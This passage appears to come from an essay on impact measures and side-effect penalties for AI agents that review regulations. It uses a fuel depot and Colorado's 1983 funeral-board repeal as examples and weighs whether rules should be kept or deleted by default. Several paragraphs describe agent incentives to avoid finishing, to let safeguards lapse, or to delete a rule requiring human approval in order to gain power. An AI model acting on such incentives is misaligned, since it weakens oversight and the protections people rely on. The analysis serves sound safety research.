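The paper also offers a worst-case version that uses only the lowest value, to guard against rare disasters. At the depot, the staff have the lowest score when both safeguards are in place. Deleting one safeguard raises that minimum from 0.79 to 0.81, so the deletion looks like an improvement even though the neighbours' risk has grown tenfold. The worst-case version compares the scores for staff and neighbours directly, although they are in different units.

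Because the agent is penalized for harm to others when it finishes, it may also have an incentive never to finish. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), repeats this point. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this incentive can't arise if the agent loses reward at every step and does not discount future rewards. A deletion tool that loses a little reward for each day it takes would meet the first condition.

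Some evidence from language-model agents suggests that penalties for harm to absent people can help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do one another favours, some of which are traps that can harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to an organization with rules, but the researchers knew which team was absent and could tell when a favour harmed it. A reviewer of old regulations often doesn't know who is absent or whether removing a rule would harm them.

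Penalizing gains is still useful when the agent is the one who gains. For example, a rulebook may require a person to approve each deletion. An agent that deleted this rule would become more powerful without immediately reducing what anyone else could do. Turner and colleagues penalized gains for this reason. A sensible measure would penalize any increase in the agent's own powers, but only losses for everyone else. It would need a list of the rules that restrain the agent.

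### When doing nothing deletes the rule

When a rule has a sunset provision, the inaction baseline can penalize the agent for keeping it, because the rule would expire if the agent did nothing. In 2024, the Colorado General Assembly postponed the expiry of parts of its mortuary law from 1 July 2024 to 1 September 2029, which continued the registration of funeral homes and crematories (*Sunset Continue Mortuary Science Code Regulation*, 2024).

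Suppose both of the depot's safeguards will expire today unless the agent renews them. In the inaction baseline, they expire and the depot is gone within a year. If the agent renews them, the depot will probably still be standing then, and a measure that counts both gains and losses gives a penalty of 0.79. The same measure gives no penalty if the agent lets them lapse. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty in either case, so the agent will let the safeguards lapse if renewing them takes any effort or lowers its score.

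Krakovna and colleagues chose this feature deliberately. In their 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default, and bad outcomes that the agent did not cause "don't count as side effects". Excluding those outcomes is reasonable for a robot in a restaurant, which shouldn't interfere with other people's dinner, but it is a poor fit for a reviewer whose job is to decide what expires.

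The best repair is a baseline in which every rule stays in force and everything else develops as it would have done. A lookback and a sunset review would then start from the same comparison. Only the rules should be frozen. Under a simple penalty for any change from the start, SafeLife agents in an area where new cells kept appearing would destroy the source of the cells to keep the area from changing. An agent that tried to keep the whole depot as it was might similarly obstruct new equipment, new staff or somebody else's lawful repeal of a rule.

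This baseline treats keeping a rule as harmless, but some rules do harm by staying in force, such as one that requires outdated medical treatment. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to design the baseline when inaction is dangerous. For a rulebook, an expert would have to identify which rules are harmful to keep.

### Rules that can be re-enacted

A repeal looks reversible if the legislature can pass the law again next year, and the table shows no penalty for reversible deletions without a look-ahead. AUP also penalizes easily reversed actions only lightly. Guards that block irreversible actions, such as the one in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, would presumably let a repeal through for the same reason. Passing the law again restores its text, but by then the inspectors have found other jobs and the records have stopped, and the new vote does not undo the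 harm people suffered in the meantime.

One fix is for the impact measure to track the protection that exists in practice instead of the law's text, and to count the time needed to rebuild that protection. Suppose a state would need five years to hire and train new inspectors after restoring a law. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the reachability of working inspections falls from 1 to 0.9^5, or 0.59, when the last inspector leaves, while the reachability of the text hardly changes. The reviewer would need to know how long recovery takes, which an agency might estimate from how long the programme took to set up.

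Even this is optimistic, because Krakovna and colleagues define reachability by the best policy for getting to a state, which amounts to assuming that people will rebuild as fast as they can once they want to. Colorado did not require routine inspections of funeral homes again until 2024, 41 years after it abolished the board. At the same discount factor, a 41-year delay gives a reachability of about 0.01. A reviewer should therefore base reachability on a forecast of what the legislature will do, which might be nothing until there is a scandal.

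Slow correction is also a problem for the theory used to interpret the penalty's weight. In the game by Turner and colleagues, the weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of correction at each step. If correction takes 41 years on average, the yearly p is 1/41 and the weight is 0.025. If it takes two years on average, the weight is 1. So the longer a mistaken repeal is likely to last, the less weight the agent gives to preserving options.

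The game accounts for harm before the correction through the agent's average reward across its possible objectives. If some of those objectives reward protection, the agent has reason to avoid a long delay. But a deletion objective counts only deletions, so if the designer uses it in place of that average, the calculation leaves out the harm during those 41 years. This omission comes from the designer's choice of objective, not from an error in the theorem. The fix is to include an estimate of protective value in the ordinary reward, since a penalty for lost options can't replace it.

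### Harm done later by other people

The harm from deleting a safeguard comes when an operator overfills the tank, perhaps years later. The agent's model must therefore predict how people will behave under the new rules as well as how tanks and gauges work. For example, when the depot allows afternoon unloading, the model has to predict that the staff will skip the alarm test instead of moving it to the evening.

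With an inaction baseline that starts before the agent's first action, the agent can expect a penalty when the accident happens, so it has a reason to avoid the deletion even without a special look-ahead. But this works only if somebody is still scoring the agent when the accident happens. A tool that submits its list in March and shuts down in April will never receive the penalty for a later accident. The stepwise baseline needs a look-ahead to discourage the deletion, and even with one, it gives the agent no reason to repair the damage afterwards, as in the example of the open front door.

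The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but it is hard to choose how far. Most of the agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds looked nine steps ahead. With one step per year, that would miss a once-in-50-years loss most of the time. Looking further ahead can also change which deletion seems worse. If the measure compares the depot's state after one year, the penalty is 0.07 for the first deletion and 0.72 for the second. After ten years, the penalties are 0.44 and 0.28, because a depot with one safeguard has only a 35% chance of lasting that long. Both results are correct for their periods, so the owner has to decide whether an accident next year is worse than one in ten years. The measure in the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues averages over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties are 0.31 and 0.34, so the two deletions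 seem about equally bad.

Penalties can also be too low when different people propose the deletions. If one reviewer proposes removing the worker and another proposes removing the alarm, and each compares the proposal with the existing rulebook, each finds a penalty of 0.07. These add up to 0.14, but the penalty for deleting both is 0.79. The penalty should therefore be calculated for all the deletions together. This requires knowing what everyone else is deleting, which is feasible within one agency but much harder when a fire department and a labour inspectorate each remove one of the safeguards.

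Reports of harm can partly replace forecasts. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also tested automatic feedback on errors caused by an agent's earlier changes. One version listed the files edited in the last round, and another identified the exact code that broke the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways, without the loss of cooperation that came with the penalty. At the depot, the cause would be less certain. If an accident happens with only the alarm in place, there is a 90% chance that the second worker would have prevented it, but nobody can rerun the day to find out. Feedback also comes too late if the first error destroys the depot.

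### Colorado in 1983

Colorado's abolition of its funeral board is a rough test of these ideas on a real repeal. The main evidence of what legislators could have known is the 1977 audit and sunset review, which the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies (2002) still consulted 25 years later. The table shows the results that several versions of an impact measure would probably have given, with the baseline being that the rulebook stays in force.

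| What the measure compares | Probable result in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Which laws the state could have in future | No penalty, since legislators could re-enact the board |
| Newcomers' ability to enter the trade, gains and losses | A penalty for letting more people in |
| Earnings of licensed staff, losses only | A penalty for ending a wage premium that customers had paid for |
| Ability to achieve random goals | Little or no penalty |
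| Families' ability to find out how a funeral home treats a body, losses only | A penalty for ending inspections, and little for ending licences |

An impact measure that uses a random set of goals would probably miss a body hidden in a back room, because the body interferes with almost nobody's goals except the family's, whereas a wedged box interferes with many goals.

The families' goal does much better, and it avoids most of the problem of distant harm. No reviewer in 1983 could have forecast the bodies in Pueblo, but families lost a way of finding out about hidden bodies as soon as the state stopped requiring inspections. Under the 1978 law, a funeral home that started to hide bodies could expect a visit after 18 months on average, much sooner than anyone found the bodies in Pueblo. It is therefore much easier to measure a lost ability to detect harm than to predict the harm, and AUP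 and similar measures are designed to measure abilities.

The necessary facts were available. Legislators knew that their own law required inspections, and they could have established that no other agency routinely visited funeral homes and that families can't identify ashes. They could not have known how often abuse would occur, so the size of the penalty would have been a guess. Suppose one home in 1,000 started to hide bodies each year. In a state with 200 homes, that is one every five years. If inspectors found each after 18 months, an average of 0.3 such homes would be operating at any time. If discovery took ten years without inspections, the average would be two. If abuse were ten times rarer, both averages would fall to a tenth, but the average without inspections would still be nearly seven times the average with them.

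The measure would also have needed to assess inspections and licences separately. Colorado's current process allows this. According to *The Sunset Process*, from the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, reviewers can examine either a whole agency or one specified function, and can recommend continuing it with changes. A reviewer in 1983 who scored the board as a whole would have weighed the families' loss against lower funeral prices, and might reasonably have chosen the lower prices.

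Adjusting the penalty's weight from experience would not have helped much, because a method like Overman and Bayati's would have reduced the penalty during the decades when nobody was recording the harm.

Once somebody has thought of the families and what they cannot check, the answer is fairly obvious without the formula. The measure is still useful because it prompts the reviewer to consider what each group of people will no longer be able to do or find out. But it can't supply the list of groups, and in 1983 a list based on who came to the hearings would probably have included funeral directors and left out the families.

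Colorado may also have lost little in practice. Denver7's *Two new funeral home inspectors are a first for CO* describes routine visits to funeral homes, by inspectors who started work in 2025, as something that "has never been done before". If that is right, the old board may have made few of the visits that the 1978 law required. A measure based on the text of the law would then have overstated the loss in 1983, while one based on practice would have given almost no penalty, because families were already unprotected. In that case it would have been better to start the inspections, but a measure that penalizes only losses gives an agent no reason to recommend that.

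## Whether the default should be to keep or to delete

Somebody has to decide in advance what happens to a rule when nobody can tell whether it is useful. A lookback keeps such a rule and a sunset provision deletes it. The arguments for each default rest on several premises, most of them only partly true.

### The case for keeping

People often write a rule after something has gone wrong, so an existing rule may be evidence of a harm that everyone has since forgotten. But many rules exist because somebody wanted less competition. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing laws, studied 494 "sunrise" reviews, in which 15 states assessed proposals to regulate an occupation. Occupational and professional associations started at least 83% of these reviews, and consumer advocates 4%. Reviewers declined to recommend a licence about 80% of the time, yet legislatures eventually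 created 84 of the 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended. A licence is therefore fairly weak evidence that unlicensed workers did harm. The reviewers' scepticism isn't conclusive either. Colorado's reviewers recommended a new licence in only 8% of their reviews, and they rejected licensing for funeral directors three times before the discovery at Penrose.

A second reason for keeping rules is that lost protection is hard to restore, as Colorado's 41 years without required inspections suggest. But unwanted rules can be just as hard to remove. Sims, an environmental economist, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility also create an irreversibility, often a larger one than environmental damage does. Thornton and Timmons found that in four of the eight cases where a state ended a licence, people soon tried to bring it back.

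The third reason is that waiting keeps the choice open. Economists usually trace this idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice about a tract of land over two periods. An owner who develops the land now can't undo it. An owner who holds off can decide in the second period, after learning what the land is worth in each use. Applied to a rule, the extra value of deciding later is

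E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]),

where E is the expected value as seen today. This is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can do at least as well as someone who chooses before.

Suppose a rule costs $1 million a year, and there is an even chance that the hazard it guards against is real. If the hazard is real, the rule prevents an expected $4 million a year of harm. Deleting the rule therefore gains $1 million a year if the hazard is imaginary and loses a net $3 million a year if it is real. That is an average loss of $1 million a year, so an owner who must decide now should keep the rule. An owner who will find out whether the hazard is real before deciding can delete the rule only if the hazard is imaginary, for an expected gain of $0.5 million a year.

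That gain depends on learning something. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay achieves nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption often fails for rules, because a rule that works keeps people from seeing the hazard. The benefit of waiting is therefore a good reason to keep a rule only if somebody uses the time to investigate.

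Waiting can also do permanent harm. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two irreversibilities. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favors acting early, but money spent on preventing it cannot be recovered, which favors waiting. In one example, a policy costs $2 billion and has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion, yet waiting ten years before deciding is better by $87 million. If the pollutant clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the answer reverses, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

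Pindyck's example concerns a new policy. Once a rule is in force, firms have already bought the equipment, and repeal won't return their money. The sunk costs that were a reason against adopting the rule are therefore not a reason to delete it.

### The case for deleting

Rules tend to accumulate because their supporters can keep proposing them. According to the Institute for Justice, some occupations sought a review in the same state as many as five times, and legislatures that created a licence against a reviewer's advice did so an average of eight years later. If a bad proposal has a one-in-five chance each time, it has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. Once it passes, a default of keeping rules protects it. But growth alone doesn't show that a rulebook is wasteful, because new hazards can require new rules.

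People who benefit from a rule defend it, which is a real problem for reviews of existing rules. But an expiry date may make the problem worse, because licence holders will ask for renewal and people who don't know that a rule protects them will not. Deletion by default could therefore keep the rules that have the best lobbyists behind them and drop the ones that protect the public.

Lookbacks and sunset reviews have rarely led to repeal, so if the default is to keep, nearly everything stays in place. But counting only repeals may understate what reviews achieve. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 sunset reports, Baugus and Bose found that two led to abolition and seven others led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations.

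Finally, obsolete rules waste money and sometimes kill people. Baugus and Bose cite an estimate that Minnesota saved $42 for every dollar it spent on sunset reviews. Until 2020, US rules required many patients taking methadone for opioid addiction to collect their dose at a clinic almost every day. Methadone lowers the risk of a fatal overdose, so these rules plausibly killed some patients by driving them out of treatment. Such harms are a strong reason to look for obsolete rules, but a weaker reason to delete rules that nobody has examined, because some of those will be keeping people alive.

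### The reversal test

People may also favour an existing rule just because it exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study it cites, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their own service and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

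Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Anyone who thinks that changing some quantity would be bad should ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If so, they should explain why the present value is the best one nearby, since few values are. At the depot, a manager who opposes both raising the 90,000-litre fill limit to 92,000 and lowering it to 88,000 would have to explain why 90,000 is better than either.

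The manager may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution can make some biological quantities close to optimal, and a history of revision after accidents might do the same for a rule. But they warn that conditions change and that evolution doesn't select for human welfare. Rules have similar problems, because lobbying doesn't select for it either. A second possible answer is the cost of switching, which may be why the United States has not gone metric. A third is risk, since leaving things alone can be sensible if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, even when the present value probably isn't the best.

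Their *double reversal test* helps account for the difficulty of switching. Suppose the depot's drivers spend 20 minutes on a form, and the manager opposes making it longer or shorter. A new county law then adds 10 minutes of paperwork, so the depot shortens its form by 10 minutes to keep the total at 20. Years later the county repeals its law, which leaves the drivers with 10 minutes of paperwork. If nobody wants to lengthen the form again, the manager should admit that 10 minutes is better than the original 20.

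The reversal test gives a reviewer good reason to ask why a limit is set where it is, but it doesn't establish that an unexplained rule should be deleted. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive about large changes, and deleting a rule is usually the largest change available in one direction. The test may also support making the rule stricter. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that people can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

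### A threshold for deletion

If the owner knows the numbers, no default is necessary. Let s be the yearly saving from deleting a rule, p the yearly chance of the loss that the rule prevents, and L the size of that loss. The owner should delete the rule if

s > p × L.

The saving from deleting a rule should include only costs that would stop. If deleting a rule saves $1 million a year and the rule prevents a $200 million loss, deletion breaks even when the chance of that loss without the rule is 0.5% a year, or an average of one loss every 200 years. If the loss would happen more often than that, the owner should keep the rule.

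Usually the owner doesn't know whether the hazard is real. If q is the probability that it is, and h is the expected yearly harm if it is, the owner should delete the rule when q is below s/h. With s at $1 million and h at $4 million, that threshold is 25%.

The owner could also pay somebody to find out. A check that always gives the right answer is worth, per year, the smaller of

(1 − q) × s and q × (h − s).

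The first expression is the saving missed by keeping a useless rule, and the second is the net loss from deleting a useful one. In the example, the check is worth most at the 25% threshold, at $0.75 million a year. At 1% it is worth only $30,000 a year, because the owner would delete the rule anyway and would rarely be wrong.

Over ten years, a check at even odds is worth $5 million, far more than several thousand hours of staff time. The default hardly matters for a rule this large, because the owner should investigate. For a rule with a thousandth of the cost and a thousandth of the potential harm, a check is worth at most $7,500 over ten years. If a review takes 300 hours at $50 an hour, it costs $15,000, so the outcome will depend on the default. An AI tool that made checks much cheaper would leave fewer rules to the default, provided that its answers were reliable.

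Irreversibility changes the threshold as well. Suppose that a mistaken deletion lasts R years before somebody corrects it, and a mistaken decision to keep the rule lasts K years. Ignoring discounting, the owner should delete the rule if

(1 − q) × s × K > q × (h − s) × R.

The table applies this to the same rule. Forty years is roughly how long Colorado went without requiring inspections.

| A mistaken deletion lasts | A mistaken decision to keep lasts | Delete if the chance that the hazard is real is below |
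|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 25% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 6% |
| 40 years | 1 year | 0.8% |
| 40 years | 40 years | 25% |
| 5 years | 40 years | 73% |

People who favor keeping rules by default often have the third row in mind, while those who favor deleting them are often thinking of the last row. The threshold depends on whether a mistaken deletion would last longer than a mistaken decision to keep the rule, and this differs from rule to rule. A mistaken deletion may be reversed soon if customers can see the damage, but it may last for decades if the harm is rare or hidden. A single default for a whole rulebook is therefore hard to defend, although an organization may still need one for rules it can't classify.

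The value of waiting should not distract from estimating the harm itself. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but what the forests were worth mattered considerably more.

### Procedures between the two defaults

An organization could require equally good reasons for keeping a rule and for deleting it, unlike SweetREX, which asked staff for much more explanation when they kept one. US courts already apply a version of this. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that courts must review an agency's repeal of a safety rule by the same standard as its adoption of one. The repealed rule had required new cars to have air bags or automatic seat belts. According to a Justice Department brief, the government gathered a massive amount of evidence and kept the requirement essentially unchanged in 1984. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency,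 estimates that frontal air bags saved 2,790 lives in 2017. Carmakers would have installed some of those air bags anyway, but making the agency explain its repeal may still have saved many lives.

Law & Liberty's *The State Farm Case and the Promotion of Deregulation* argues that repeals should face an easier test than new rules, because a new rule coerces the public while a repeal withdraws coercion, and because agencies may benefit from regulating too much. Both points have some force, but a reviewer can count coercion as part of a rule's burden and still has to estimate the protection the rule provides. Applying the same test to both choices also doesn't settle cases where nobody can justify either keeping or deleting a rule, so somebody still has to choose a default.

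Agencies can try to avoid the burden. The EPA asked a court to invalidate its own 2024 limit on soot, which could have spared it the work of justifying a repeal through the usual process. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously refused in June 2026. The administration has also asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal judges can strike down agency rules for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they can't, a successful challenge to a repeal might protect only the people who sued.

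Limiting how many related constraints are removed at once would help when safeguards back each other up. Governments rarely seem to do this on purpose, though legislatures have come close by accident. The successful repeals that Thornton and Timmons found each covered one occupation, while the attempts to end many licences together failed. A 2013 Indiana bill, for example, would have ended about 14 licences over five years unless legislators voted to keep them. It passed the senate but never got a hearing in the house. These results show what legislatures will pass but provide little evidence about safety.

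Spacing out deletions helps only if somebody reassesses the remaining rules after each one. The limit on deletions should also apply to each hazard separately, such as one deletion a year among all the rules that prevent overflows. A reviewer can sort rules by hazard without knowing exactly how they interact, although the depot's unloading rule, which a marshal wrote to protect schoolchildren, would still end up in the wrong group.

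A trial suspension can work well when harm would be frequent and visible. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, US regulators let clinics give stable methadone patients up to 28 days of doses to take home. Researchers checked death certificates, which didn't depend on the clinics' own reports, and found no clear evidence that the change had increased deaths. The government made it permanent in 2024. The pandemic disrupted much else at the same time, which makes the effect of the change hard to isolate, but suspending the rule still produced evidence about its effects that regulators hadn't gained in decades of keeping it.

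Trials are much less useful for rare disasters. If a loss would occur once in 50 years on average, a five-year suspension has about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of passing without one. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one loss, the trial would have to last 114 years at one site, or five years at 23 similar sites. A better trial would count near misses. In the first version of the depot, operators would overfill a tank ten times a year without safeguards. If the owner suspends the second worker's check for a year and leaves the alarm on, the alarm should record about ten errors, at an expected cost of $99,000 in extra overflows. This would show how often operators make mistakes, but the owner would also have to test how reliably the alarm catches them.

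Monitoring with automatic restoration goes further, because the constraint returns without a new decision to adopt it. The UN Security Council used this method in 2015, when it agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move. By then Iran had been exceeding the limits for about six years, following the US withdrawal from the deal in 2018. The clause restored the sanctions quickly once triggered, but it could not undo what had happened in the meantime. An automatic clause for the depot should therefore respond to near misses,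 and the owner should keep enough trained staff to restart the check.

The last option is to remove the burden and keep the protection. When Utah exempted hair braiders from its cosmetology licence, it kept the licence for everyone else but cut the required training from 2,000 hours to 1,600. Thornton and Timmons report no evidence on whether the cut harmed customers.

The 1984 car-safety rule was a more ambitious version. It would have dropped the requirement for air bags or automatic belts if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring seat belt use by April 1989. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met the conditions, so the requirement stayed. The government had named the substitute in advance and would drop the requirement only if the substitute was in place. Colorado instead dropped its requirements for funeral directors and relied on a voluntary certificate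 that few of them held.
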